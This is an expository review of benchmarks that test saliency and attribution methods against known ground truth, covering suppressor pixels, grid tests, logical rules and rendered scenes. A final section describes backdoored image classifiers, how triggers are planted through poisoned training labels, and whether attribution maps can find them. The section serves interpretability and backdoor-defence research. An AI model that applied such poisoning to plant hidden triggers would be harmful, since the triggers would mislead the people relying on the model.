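The class depends on the sign of $s_1 s_2$, and the best model computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. Its derivatives are $s_2$ for the first pixel, $s_1$ for the second and $s_1 - s_2$ for the suppressor, $x_3$. If $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, the derivatives are −1, 1 and 2, so the two informative pixels make up 67 per cent of the image but have only 50 per cent of the total absolute derivative. If the two signals are equal, the suppressor's derivative is zero.

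### Is it a mistake to highlight a suppressor?

One objection is that the model does use $x_2$. When $s = 1$, raising $x_2$ by 2 changes the output from 1 to −1 and reverses the prediction. If a map should reflect what the model uses, it should give $x_2$ some weight, and a benchmark that penalises this rewards unfaithful maps. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise several benchmarks for tabular data for similar reasons.

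Clark and colleagues concede in *EXACT* that suppressors can be useful to a model, but argue that people will misread a map that highlights them. A network that recognises objects might use the background to correct for the lighting, and a user who saw the background highlighted could conclude that it was evidence for the class. Gjølbye and colleagues give a medical example. A model could detect epilepsy from seizure activity in one part of the brain and use a healthy part to measure noise. If the map highlights both, a doctor may think the healthy part is diseased.

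*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* therefore defines an important feature as one that is statistically related to the class. Under this definition, $x_2$ should get zero importance. Clark and colleagues add that common faithfulness tests can give a map a better score for putting any amount of weight on suppressors.

A technique known as the Pattern method meets this definition for linear models. It scores each pixel by its covariance with the model's output, that is, by how much the two rise and fall together across the data. In the two-pixel example the output is $s$, so

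$$\text{Cov}(x_1, s) = \text{Var}(s), \qquad \text{Cov}(x_2, s) = 0$$

PatternLocal extends this to other models. It fits a linear function near the image, as LIME does, then measures how the pixels or superpixels vary with that function's output across similar training images.

But covariance causes the opposite mistake, giving credit to pixels the model ignores. If we add a third pixel, $x_3 = s$, and the model still computes $x_1 - x_2$, the third pixel's covariance with the output is also $\text{Var}(s)$, so it gets the same score as $x_1$. If every positive X-ray had a watermark and a network ignored it, the Pattern method would still highlight the watermark, the same kind of false alarm as with the hospital tags.

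Neither definition suits every user. A doctor looking for signs of disease has good reason to want the suppressor left out. An engineer who wants to know what could make the model fail needs to see it, because the model will go wrong if the relationship between $x_1$ and $x_2$ changes. Shapley values can give an answer in between. When they are based on the best accuracy that each set of pixels allows, they give the suppressor 16 per cent of the credit. That accuracy is 50 per cent with no pixels or only $x_2$, 84 per cent with $x_1$ alone, and 100 per cent with both.

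This makes the results with smoothed noise difficult to interpret, because a low score could come from a bad map or from a good map of a network that uses the background. With white noise, suppressors can't explain a low score, though the network may still have learned some useless weights on background pixels during training.

By the same reasoning, some of PatternLocal's advantage must come from something other than removing suppressors, which is what Gjølbye and colleagues designed it to do. They write that its maps looked better than the others most clearly in white noise, which has no suppressors. One possibility is that using many training images averages out random noise in the map.

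### Artificial lesions in brain scans

Edge filters are unusually well suited to sharp shapes on smooth backgrounds. Gjølbye and colleagues also used a more realistic set of 7,500 images, made from brain scans of healthy adults. Each image has three to five artificial lesions, and a convolutional network has to tell whether their outlines are regular or irregular. The table gives the average share of each map's weight that fell on the lesions, calculated from the published errors. The last column gives the earth mover's distance itself, not 1 minus the distance, so lower is better.

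| Method | Attribution share | Distance from the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 10.6% | 0.101 |
| DeepLIFT | 10.3% | 0.103 |
| GradientSHAP | 10.2% | 0.102 |
| Gradient | 6.7% | 0.124 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 6.7% | 0.124 |
| Sobel filter | 5.0% | 0.137 |
| Laplace filter | 4.4% | 0.131 |
| PatternLocal | 3.1% | 0.166 |
| LIME | 2.9% | 0.171 |

Integrated Gradients put about twice as much weight on the lesions as the Sobel filter did. This is the clearest success for the gradient-based methods in these experiments, although Integrated Gradients still put nearly 90 per cent of its weight outside the lesions. LIME and PatternLocal did worse than both edge filters.

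Gjølbye and colleagues suspect that the two superpixel methods did badly because they give small scores to many irrelevant superpixels. When the researchers counted only scores above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1, PatternLocal had the lowest distance, while LIME and the edge filters got worse. The gradient-based methods became very erratic, and their few brightest pixels were in the right place only about half the time. For the brain scans, the paper's claim that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods therefore depends on ignoring most of each map.

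### Cutting part of an image off from the output

In all these tests, the network might be using the background. Rao and colleagues removed that possibility in experiments published in 2022 by changing the network so that parts of the image could not affect the score.

The first test was the grid pointing game, which joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid. Each method produces a map for one class, and its score is the fraction of the map's positive weight that falls on the matching photograph. A uniform map scores 0.25. An edge filter should also average about 0.25 because every quarter contains a photograph, so a method can't do well just by tracing edges.

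Rao and colleagues used VGG11 and ResNet-18, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They included only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99 per cent confidence, and they made 2,000 maps per method in each test.

A network that sees the whole grid may detect evidence for a class in the wrong quarter. In one grid, two dog breeds looked alike, and the second dog influenced the score for the first. A stricter test, DiFull, prevents this by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving it its own final classifier. Three quarters of the image then cannot influence the score, so any weight a map puts there is a mistake. Two opposite corners contain photographs of the same class, so a map can't succeed just by highlighting everything that looks like that class.

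| Method | Ordinary grid | Disconnected quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient and Guided Backpropagation, at the pixels | Poor, close to chance | Nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM, at the last convolutional layer | Good | Highlights both photographs of the repeated class |
| Occlusion, at the pixels | Better at later layers | Good |
| RISE | Poor | Poor |

RISE is a perturbation-based method. It hides random parts of the image, here 1,000 times, and scores each pixel by how the network responds when that pixel is visible. Irrelevant pixels that are often visible together with relevant ones also get high scores.

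The nearly perfect results are weak evidence that gradient-based methods can find the right pixels. If a pixel cannot affect the score, its derivative is zero by definition, so these methods could hardly fail. Occlusion has the same advantage, because covering a disconnected photograph does not change the score. Grad-CAM's failure is more informative. It averages the derivatives over the whole grid, so it cannot identify which of the two similar photographs produced the score. A map divided equally between them would get 0.5, twice the chance level, even though half its weight would be on a photograph that cannot affect the score.

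Grad-CAM's advantage on the ordinary grid came largely from being applied to the last convolutional layer. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient to that layer too, they did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did badly when applied to early layers.

Maps that scored poorly at the pixels could still contain useful information. Blurring the Integrated Gradients maps greatly improved their scores on both networks. On VGG11, after blurring with a filter 257 pixels wide on 448 by 448 images, Integrated Gradients at the pixels beat Grad-CAM at the last layer.

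A simple calculation shows how blurring can make such a difference. Suppose the pixel scores average 0.1 in the correct quarter and −0.1 elsewhere, with independent random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. About half the pixels in every quarter are then positive, and the correct quarter gets only 30 per cent of the positive weight. Blurring that averages over 10,000 pixels reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01. Almost no scores outside the correct quarter are then positive, so its share rises to close to 100 per cent.

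Blurring improved Input × Gradient on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the reason was batch normalisation, a step in ResNet-18 that recentres the numbers between layers and so scrambles their signs. They repeated the test on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, and blurring did not help there either. A method's result on one network may therefore not hold on another.

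A network with high accuracy on *XAI-TRIS* must be using the pieces, but it may also be using the background. DiFull guarantees that only the connected quarter of the image can matter, though it cannot show which pixels within that quarter do.

### Shapes hidden in "Where's Waldo?" scenes

The most recent test with simple shapes uses much busier backgrounds. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles on scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Each shape was either filled or empty, which made six classes, and its colour, size, angle and position varied at random. Some shapes were very small, to challenge the coarse class activation maps that Grad-CAM and related methods produce.

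All six classes had the same range of backgrounds, so a network that ignored the shapes would be right about 17 per cent of the time. The study's four networks were right about 99 per cent of the time on new scenes. Domeniconi and colleagues applied five class activation methods and five others, including LIME and Integrated Gradients.

The score is the cosine similarity between each map and the true shape, which is 1 for a perfect match. A constant map, which represents chance, scores $\sqrt{a}$ when the shape covers a fraction $a$ of the image. Chance is therefore 0.1 for a shape covering 1 per cent of the image and 0.3 for one covering 9 per cent, well above the fraction covered in both cases.

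The main aim was to learn which evaluation metrics can be trusted on ordinary photographs, where the correct map is unknown. A popular metric, Average Drop, multiplies the photograph by its map and measures how much the network's confidence falls. A map of all ones leaves the photograph unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. A combined metric, ADCC, is meant to prevent this by also rewarding small maps and maps that stay the same when recomputed on the masked image.

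Domeniconi and colleagues fooled both metrics with a map that was 0.5 nearly everywhere. It halves the brightness of the photograph, which the network may still recognise. If confidence falls by 10 per cent, the three parts of ADCC are 0.9, 0.5 for size and 1 for stability, and their harmonic mean is

$$\frac{3}{1/0.9 + 1/0.5 + 1/1} \approx 0.73$$

Their replacement, ARCC, swaps Average Drop for a test that compares removing the highest-scoring pixels first with removing the lowest-scoring first. A nearly constant map gives no useful order, so it scores close to zero on this test and on the harmonic mean. On the hidden shapes, ARCC agreed with the cosine similarities better than any other metric tested, and Average Drop agreed least. On a second artificial dataset, of birds with removable parts, ARCC did about as well as the removal test alone.

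The researchers then used ARCC to score the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. LIME averaged between 0.14 and 0.26, depending on the network. DeepLIFT scored 0.54 on VGG11 but only 0.07 on a Swin transformer. They also tried multiplying class activation maps from several layers, so that a spot stays bright only if every layer highlights it. This raised the score in 13 of 20 combinations of method and network, but in only one of five on the Swin transformer. The decisive regions in these photographs are unknown, so the scores are meaningful only if ARCC is a valid metric.

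Even for planted shapes, the region marked as decisive may be incomplete. Domeniconi and colleagues count any weight on the background as an error, because the background does not predict the class. But a network can distinguish an empty circle from a filled one only by using the pixels inside it, and in an empty circle those pixels show the background. If the marked region includes only the ring, a faithful map could score lower for highlighting the middle.

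## What happens when the decision depends on several regions?

In nearly all the tests so far, apart from the XOR task in *XAI-TRIS*, a single planted feature decided the class. A real network may combine several parts of an image. For example, to recognise a baseball bat, it might rely on the glove if there is a batter in the picture and on the bat if there isn't. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) used a test they call SMERF to check whether saliency maps can reveal rules of this kind. (This is Joon Sik Kim, not the Been Kim who worked on the pasted-object designs.)

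### Seven rules for a letter and two boxes

Each image is a black square of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter, a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The letter is A, B or absent, and each box is present or absent, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 groups of images. Kim and colleagues labelled the images by seven rules and trained a separate convolutional network for each rule.

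| Kind of rule | What decides the label |
|---|---|
| Simple | Whether the large box is present |
| Simple | Whether the letter is A or B |
| Complex | Whether both boxes are present |
| Complex | With the small box: whether the large box is present. Without it: the letter |
| Complex | With the large box: whether the small box is present. Without it: the letter |
| Complex | With the small box: the letter. Without it: whether the large box is present |
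| Complex | With the large box: the letter. Without it: whether the small box is present |

The researchers checked that a network had learned its rule by comparing groups of images that differ in only one object. Take the rule "1 if both boxes are present" and an image with both boxes and an A. Removing either box should change the prediction to 0, while replacing the A with a B should leave it at 1. A network that ignored the small box could not distinguish images with both boxes from images with only the large one, so it would do badly on at least one of those groups. The actual network was right on every test image in ten of the groups and on about 97 per cent of the images in the other two. Across all seven rules, the lowest accuracy in any group was 90 per cent.

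Under the both-boxes rule, if an image contains both boxes, a correct map should mark them and avoid any letter. In the other nine groups, the answer is 0 because a box is missing, so there is no visible object to mark. Kim and colleagues did not score how well maps marked the relevant objects in those groups.

### What counts as a failure

They measured the attribution share and the overlap (intersection over union). For the overlap, they selected as many pixels as the relevant objects contain. They set the threshold for success at 0.5 on both measures.

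The threshold is far above chance. The two boxes together cover 116 of the image's 4,096 pixels, or 2.8 per cent, so the chance level is 0.028 for attribution share and about 0.014 for overlap. A map with an attribution share of 0.4 would fail, even though that is 14 times the chance level.

Kim and colleagues included a random map and an edge filter as baselines, but they do not discuss how the saliency methods compared with either. For an image that contains both boxes and no letter, a random map would get an attribution share of about 0.03 and a simple Laplace filter about 0.5, as with the white square on grey. The raw image, which they did not use as a baseline, would get a perfect 1 because everything outside the boxes is black. High scores on such images are therefore weak evidence that a map depends on the network, and images that also contain an irrelevant object are a better test.

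Neither measure shows whether a map found both boxes. If the brightest pixels cover the large box and miss the small one completely, 100 of the 116 are correct, and the overlap is

$$\frac{100}{116 + 116 - 100} \approx 0.76$$

This map would pass easily, even though a viewer would conclude that only the large box mattered. Its attribution share could even be 1.

### How the methods did

On the simple rules, most methods had reasonable averages. On the complex rules, no method's average overlap reached 0.5. The results for attribution share were slightly better:

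| Methods | Average share, simple rules | Average share, complex rules |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT | Above 0.5 | Only just reaches 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM, DeepSHAP | Above 0.5 | Falls more sharply |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvolution, Guided Backpropagation | Below 0.5 | Still low |

By either measure, every method did worse in its worst group on the complex rules than on the simple ones. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on both simple rules in every group that had both relevant and irrelevant objects. On the complex rules, the only method to succeed in every such group was LRP with the ε-rule, and only on the both-boxes rule.

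The black background probably explains much of this ranking. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a black baseline, and LRP's ε-rule, all give a pixel with the value 0 a score of 0, so they cannot put weight on the background. The four methods in the bottom row do not multiply by the pixel value and can put weight anywhere. The methods in the top row would therefore do better here even if they were no better at telling the relevant objects from the irrelevant ones.

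The methods had trouble telling the objects apart. Adding an irrelevant object to the image lowered every method's attribution share, even though the rule stayed the same. Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods in the test, marked nearly every visible object under all seven rules. Someone who saw only these maps could not have worked out which rule a network was following.

The rule in the fifth row of the first table gives the clearest example. Suppose an image contains the large box and the letter B. The large box makes the small box decisive, and the small box is missing, so the label is 0 and the letter is irrelevant. Images like this produced the worst attribution share for 13 of the 15 versions of the methods, and most of those versions gave the letter more weight than the box. Most methods succeeded on images with the small box and a letter but no large box, where the letter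 is decisive. The same pattern would appear if the maps gave the letter more weight in every image.

### Can it be right to mark the letter?

Some weight on the letter is defensible, because the letter would decide the label if the large box were not there. Shapley values take this into account. Let the score be 1 when the network is sure of the label 0, and let $u$ be its score for a blank image. The letter alone gives a score of 0, because B on its own means label 1. The box gives a score of 1, with or without the letter. The Shapley values are

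$$\phi_{\text{letter}} = \tfrac12\big[(0 - u) + (1 - 1)\big] = -\tfrac{u}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{box}} = \tfrac12\big[(1 - u) + (1 - 0)\big] = 1 - \tfrac{u}{2}$$

The absolute values add up to 1, so the letter's share is $u/2$. Blank images have no label under this rule, and Kim and colleagues left them out of the training data, so $u$ could have any value. If $u$ is between 0 and 1, the letter gets between none and half of the weight.

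SMERF's correct answer assigns no importance to the letter, and is therefore too strict for methods that compare the image with a blank one. But even Shapley values would never assign more importance to the letter than to the box, and most of the maps did.

### Deeper networks, robust training and real backgrounds

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with two deeper networks, AlexNet and VGG16. For every method they tested, both the average and the worst-case overlap were again lower for the complex rules than for the simple ones.

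They also tried robust training, which teaches a network to withstand small changes designed to fool it. Earlier research had suggested that Gradient maps of robust networks highlight irrelevant objects less. With robust training, Gradient and SmoothGrad performed better on the simple rules, but all methods still performed worse on the complex ones.

Finally, they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. The networks remained 93 to 99 per cent accurate, but every method fell far short of an attribution share of 0.5 in its worst group, even on the simple rules. Backgrounds of random noise also lowered the worst scores, but by less. These lower scores fit the explanation above, since multiplying by the pixel value no longer removes the background. Scores fell less from simple to complex rules on the stadiums than on black, perhaps because the scores for the simple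 rules were already low.

### Better results on questions about rendered scenes

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) report much better results for some methods. Their network receives a picture and a question about it, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The pictures are computer renderings of three to ten solid shapes on a plain grey surface. There are 39,761 simple questions, each about one object, and 100,000 complex ones, which may involve comparisons, positions or counting. The network correctly answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions and 93.3 per cent of the complex ones.

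Asking different questions about the same picture provides a control that SMERF lacks. A map that depends only on the picture, such as the output of an edge filter, stays the same even when a new question makes a different object relevant.

The table gives average attribution shares. For complex questions, the target region consists of the objects the question singles out. The last column divides the first column of shares by the third to estimate how much of the weight on objects fell on the target.

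| Family | Method | Right object, simple questions | Right objects, complex questions | Any object, simple questions | Right object's part of the weight on objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation-based | LRP | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 89% |
| Propagation-based | Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 81% |
| Propagation-based | Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 62% |
| Gradient-based | Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 73% |
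| Gradient-based | SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 82% |
| Gradient-based | Gradient | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 74% |
| Neither | Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 28% |

The study did not test occlusion, LIME or other perturbation-based methods. Wojciech Samek, one of its authors, helped invent LRP, which ranked first.

If a map ignored the question, the right object would get on average between a tenth and a third of the weight on objects, depending on how many there were. LRP's 89 per cent is far above that range, which is good evidence that its maps reflect what the network did with the question. Grad-CAM's 28 per cent is within the range. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over the whole picture, as in the grid tests, and Arras and colleagues think this dilutes the information about which place mattered.

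Integrated Gradients and plain Gradient are about equally good at picking the right object. Integrated Gradients has a higher attribution share because it puts 3 per cent of its weight on the background, while Gradient puts 34 per cent there.

### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the difference comes from the settings. Kim and colleagues did not search for the best settings. Arras and colleagues tried several versions of each method and ten ways of combining the three colour channels, then kept whatever scored best on the simple questions. They reported scores on the same questions. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned their settings against the right answer, but on a separate set of images.

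Integrated Gradients depended heavily on the reference input. Its attribution share was 0.71 with the average colour of the images and 0.27 with black, the usual choice. SmoothGrad's share would have been at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. LRP did best with a rule that passes on only positive contributions, and very poorly with the ε-rule in every layer.

In SMERF, by contrast, the ε-rule was among the best methods, and Integrated Gradients did well with a black reference. The backgrounds can explain both reversals. A black reference keeps weight off SMERF's black background, and a grey one largely does the same for the grey background of the rendered scenes. Integrated Gradients did well in each study when the reference resembled the background, but we can't infer from either result how it would do on a photograph with no uniform background.

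The way of combining colours also raised the scores. For attribution share, Arras and colleagues found that adding up the squares of the three channels' scores worked best. Squaring favours the brightest pixels. Suppose the region covers 5 per cent of the image and its pixels score 3, while all the others score 1. With absolute values, the attribution share is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 3}{0.05 \times 3 + 0.95 \times 1} \approx 0.14$$

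Squaring the values turns the 3 into 9 and raises the share to 0.32, although the order of the pixels does not change. LRP's 0.85 is therefore not comparable with GradientSHAP's 69 per cent in the bird experiments, because Zhou and colleagues summed absolute values there.

Squaring the finished scores does not affect precision, the study's other measure. On simple questions, precision was 0.72 for LRP, 0.53 for Integrated Gradients and 0.34 for Gradient. These values are lower than the attribution shares but well above chance for a single object.

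The choice of questions also helped. Arras and colleagues scored maps only for questions the model answered correctly, and from the complex questions they excluded counting questions and questions about whether an object exists when the answer was no. They also averaged over the remaining questions, while Kim and colleagues looked for the worst group. An average can hide many poor maps. Integrated Gradients' shares on simple questions averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.27.

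In the rendered scenes, the question determines which objects matter, whereas under SMERF's conditional rules another object in the picture does, and a correct map should mark that object too. In both tasks, a map that marks only one of several relevant objects can still get a perfect attribution share, so the high scores on complex questions don't show that the maps revealed how the network combined the objects.

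One objection is that the network might use something other than the objects, such as a shadow that reveals a shape. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, which the network can answer only by looking at the object. On these questions, LRP scored 0.87 and Integrated Gradients 0.70, almost the same as for all simple questions, so shadows probably had little effect on the results.

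### Which logical relations cause trouble?

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested the logic without the added difficulties of images. Their inputs are short sequences of numbers, most of which stand for "true" or "false". Some of these numbers feed into AND, OR and XOR operations that determine the label, and others have no effect on it. XOR is true here when exactly one of its inputs is true. They trained convolutional networks and transformers, and based their main results only on networks that were 100 per cent accurate.

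The comparison covered 14 saliency methods. A method makes an error on a sequence if it scores any input needed for the answer below an irrelevant one. This test is strict because, with two needed and two irrelevant inputs, random scores would produce an error 83 per cent of the time. Six pairs of inputs are equally likely to score highest, and only one of them is the needed pair.

Averaged over all the datasets, with both labels counted equally, Integrated Gradients made the fewest errors, on 26 per cent of sequences. DeepLIFT and Deconvolution made errors on 32 per cent, KernelSHAP on 45, and Grad-CAM and the ordinary form of LRP on 46. No method was reliable for any of the relations:

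| Relation | Inputs needed for the answer | Which methods had trouble |
|---|---|---|
| AND is true, or OR is false | All of them | Many methods made more errors here than when one input was enough |
| AND is false, or OR is true | One is enough | Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ had more trouble here than when all inputs were needed |
| XOR | Usually all of them | Every method |

A two-input XOR shows why one score per input may not be enough. When both inputs are true, the output is 0, and changing either input alone would change it to 1. Yet both inputs have a Shapley value of 0 when the reference is both inputs false, where the output is also 0. This is because turning on either input raises the output by 1 if the other is off and lowers it by 1 if the other is on, and the Shapley value averages the two changes.

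Methods that change one input at a time should do better on XOR, because changing either input of a two-input XOR reverses its output. They should do worse on OR, as occlusion did in the two-pixel example. Consistent with this, feature permutation, which replaces one input with its value from another sequence, ranked first on XOR and tenth on OR when several measures were combined.

KernelSHAP's errors are harder to explain, since Shapley values handle AND and OR well in theory. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect the network's numerical score is the cause. Even when the network always predicts the right label, an irrelevant input can shift the score slightly, and KernelSHAP then gives that input some credit.

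They argue that XOR is rare in image tasks. A typical object is a combination of parts (AND) that can appear in various forms (OR), and a dog in a picture doesn't rule out a cat. Integrated Gradients ranked first and KernelSHAP second on datasets that combined AND and OR. That would be encouraging if the argument holds, but they did not test the argument on images. Kim and colleagues point out that a network may use a complicated rule even for a task that looks simple, and that nobody knows beforehand which rule it has learned.

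Schwenke and Atzmueller recommend methods that also score pairs of inputs. In the XOR example, turning on both inputs changes the output by 0, while turning on each alone changes it by 1, so the effect of the pair is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. This score shows a relation between the inputs that is missing from the two zeros. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 50 million pairs, so in practice someone would first have to group the pixels into objects or patches.

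## Can the methods find a trigger planted in a backdoored model?

A backdoored model classifies ordinary images normally but gives the same wrong answer whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a small yellow square. It learns to do this because some of its training images carry both the trigger and a false label. To test saliency maps, an experimenter can give the model the same photograph with and without the trigger. If the trigger changes the answer from "harvester" to "tench" (a fish), the map for "tench" should be bright on the yellow square, because nothing else in the photograph is different.

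Coin-toss labels can turn a network into one that only detects artefacts. A backdoored network avoids this drawback because it must still perform its original task. When Casper and colleagues planted twelve triggers in a network that recognises ImageNet's 1,000 classes, its accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points.

The comparison proves that the trigger mattered, but other pixels may have mattered too. Two of Casper and colleagues' four patch triggers work on only one class of photograph. A green star makes the network classify a wallet as an "orangutan", but it isn't meant to change the answer for other objects. The network therefore has to recognise the wallet as well as the star, and a faithful map would give both some weight. Counting only the star as correct would lower that map's score.

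An ordinary backdoored network may also need only part of the trigger, so a map that highlights one corner of it might be correct. The network may respond to similar patterns that nobody planted, too. In *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) try to prevent both problems during training. In each round, they search for other patterns that set off the backdoor and train the network to respond to them less.

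### Drawing a box around the bright part

*What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) tested seven methods on 36 backdoored networks. Half of the networks had one trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either in the bottom-right corner or in a random position. The other half had eight small triggers each, which differed in texture, colour or shape and led to eight different wrong classes.

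To score a map, they ran an edge detector on it and drew the smallest rectangle containing all the detected edges. They measured the overlap (intersection over union) between this box and the trigger. They then replaced the pixels in the box with those from the original photograph and counted how often the network gave the correct answer again, which they call the recovering rate. The table shows their published results averaged over 18 networks of each kind. Feature ablation is similar to occlusion, but it changes fixed groups of pixels instead of sliding a square. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map.

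| Method | Overlap, one trigger | Recovering rate, one trigger | Overlap, eight triggers | Recovering rate, eight triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
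| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.68 |

With eight triggers, LIME has the best recovering rate but the second-worst overlap, probably because its boxes were too big. On one ResNet-50, the model returned to the correct answer every time, although the average overlap was only 0.17. If a box contains the whole trigger, an overlap of 0.17 means the box is about six times the trigger's size.

The recovering rate doesn't penalise an oversized box. A box around the whole image restores the original photograph exactly, so it always restores the original answer. A random map could easily produce such a box, because it has bright specks near every edge of the image. Chance level on this measure may therefore be close to 100 per cent, higher than most of the methods scored. Lin and colleagues also count how many pixels still differ from the original after the repair, but a box around the whole image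 gets a perfect score on that measure too. This weakens their conclusion that only one of the seven methods reveals the entire trigger.

The overlap is better evidence. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, a box around the whole image would overlap a 20-pixel trigger by 0.008 and a 60-pixel trigger by 0.07. Every average in the table is far higher, so the maps contained information about where the trigger was. But Lin and colleagues did not make maps of the same images for a network without the backdoor, so some of the brightness might come from the square's appearance rather than the backdoor.

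Some individual results also seem to be based on very few images. The study used 100 test images, but all seven recovering rates for one VGG16 network are multiples of a quarter, and those for one ResNet-50 are multiples of a seventh.

### Sixteen methods against an edge filter

Casper and colleagues compared saliency maps with an edge filter, a control that Lin and colleagues lacked. They put patches of 64 by 64 pixels, about 8 per cent of the image, on 100 photographs and made maps for a ResNet-50 and a VGG19. They then correlated each map, and the edge filter's output, with a mask of the patch.

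Only occlusion consistently beat the filter. Gradient, LIME, feature ablation, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling (which estimates Shapley values from random orderings) did slightly better than the filter on average. The other ten methods, including Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and Deconvolution, did not beat it on average. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion is known to work poorly on small features, large features and sets of features, so it might not find other kinds of fault.

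Five of the six methods that beat the filter are perturbation-based. The signs of the scores may partly explain this. The maps had values from −1 to 1, and negative scores inside the patch lower the correlation. Suppose a map gives half of the patch's pixels a score of 1, the other half −1, and everything else 0. All its nonzero scores are inside the patch, but the average score is 0 both inside and outside, so the correlation is 0. With absolute values, the correlation would be 1. In Captum, the software library used in the study, the Gradient method removes the signs by default and Integrated Gradients keeps them, which may be why Gradient, the simpler method, did better.

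How the methods compared with the edge filter also depended on the measure. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, used the average absolute difference between the map and the mask, and most methods beat the edge filter most of the time. Unlike correlation, this difference depends on a map's overall brightness. An edge filter highlights much of a photograph, and every bright pixel outside the patch increases the difference, while a mostly dark map has a small difference even if it doesn't highlight the patch.

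### Putting the clean pixels back

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) describe a test called BackX in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They used ImageNet and two collections of smaller images, CIFAR-10 (everyday objects and animals) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The main trigger was a half-transparent watermark. On ImageNet, the backdoored ResNet-34 gave the planted wrong answer for 99.8 per cent of watermarked images. Its accuracy on clean images was 71.7 per cent, compared with 72.4 per cent for a normal network.

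BackX replaces the highest-scoring pixels in the marked image with those from the clean photograph. It then measures how often the model still gives the wrong answer and what fraction of the trigger's pixels were replaced, called the *trigger recall*. It replaces the same number of pixels for each method, so a method can't score well by highlighting everything. The trigger recall expected by chance is the fraction of the image replaced.

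The chance level is harder to predict when the measure is how often the model still gives the wrong answer, because some triggers stop working after slight damage. Yang and colleagues also tested an invisible trigger that differed from image to image. They left ImageNet out of that test because even random maps easily removed the trigger from large images, so removing it would not have shown that a method could locate the trigger.

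They compared nine methods in three groups:

| Group | Methods |
|---|---|
| Class activation maps | Grad-CAM; FullGrad, which also uses the gradients of the biases |
| Gradient-based | Gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Grad-CAM |
| Integration-based | Integrated Gradients and three variants (IG-Uniform, AGI and LPI) that use other reference inputs or paths |

The gradient- and integration-based methods generally did better than the class activation maps. Gradient-based methods did best on CIFAR-10, and integration-based methods on the traffic signs. The integration-based methods were also more consistent across the three datasets. SmoothGrad and AGI were the best at locating the trigger. Guided Grad-CAM did much better than plain Grad-CAM, as it had in Lin and colleagues' overlap scores. All nine methods were better at lowering the wrong class's score than at restoring the correct class's score.

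BackX did not include the methods that had done best in Casper and colleagues' test. Yang and colleagues left out occlusion and LIME because they consider perturbation-based methods unreliable and think they require too much computation. They excluded Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and DeepLIFT for failing certain axioms, an objection that Sundararajan and colleagues had also raised. These objections may be reasonable, but they aren't evidence of how well the methods find triggers. For defending against backdoors, the paper recommends "perturbation-based" methods, which must mean methods such as SmoothGrad and AGI that average over altered images, since it tested no others.

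### Why the rankings differ

Trigger size can reverse the ranking of methods even within one study. In Lin and colleagues' tests with a single 20-pixel trigger, LIME had an average recovering rate of 0.94, against 0.75 for Gradient. With a 60-pixel trigger, LIME's rate fell to 0.67, while Gradient's was 0.74. Position also mattered for occlusion, whose average overlap for 60-pixel triggers was 0.54 when the trigger was in the corner but 0.15 when it was placed at random.

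Lin and colleagues blame occlusion's window, which moves in fixed steps and so may not line up with a trigger in an arbitrary place. But misalignment should matter most for small triggers, and the overlap for 20-pixel triggers hardly changed, from 0.50 to 0.47. Another possibility is that a network trained to respond to a grey square anywhere also responds to a large piece of one, so covering part of the square makes little difference, as in the two-pixel example.

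This failure is hard to reconcile with Casper and colleagues' results, in which occlusion ranked first with patches of almost the same size. Their patches were pictures, such as a smiley face or a strawberry, and covering part of a picture may damage it more than covering part of a plain square. The size and step of the occlusion window may also have differed. Both groups mostly used standard settings, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might have improved occlusion's results.

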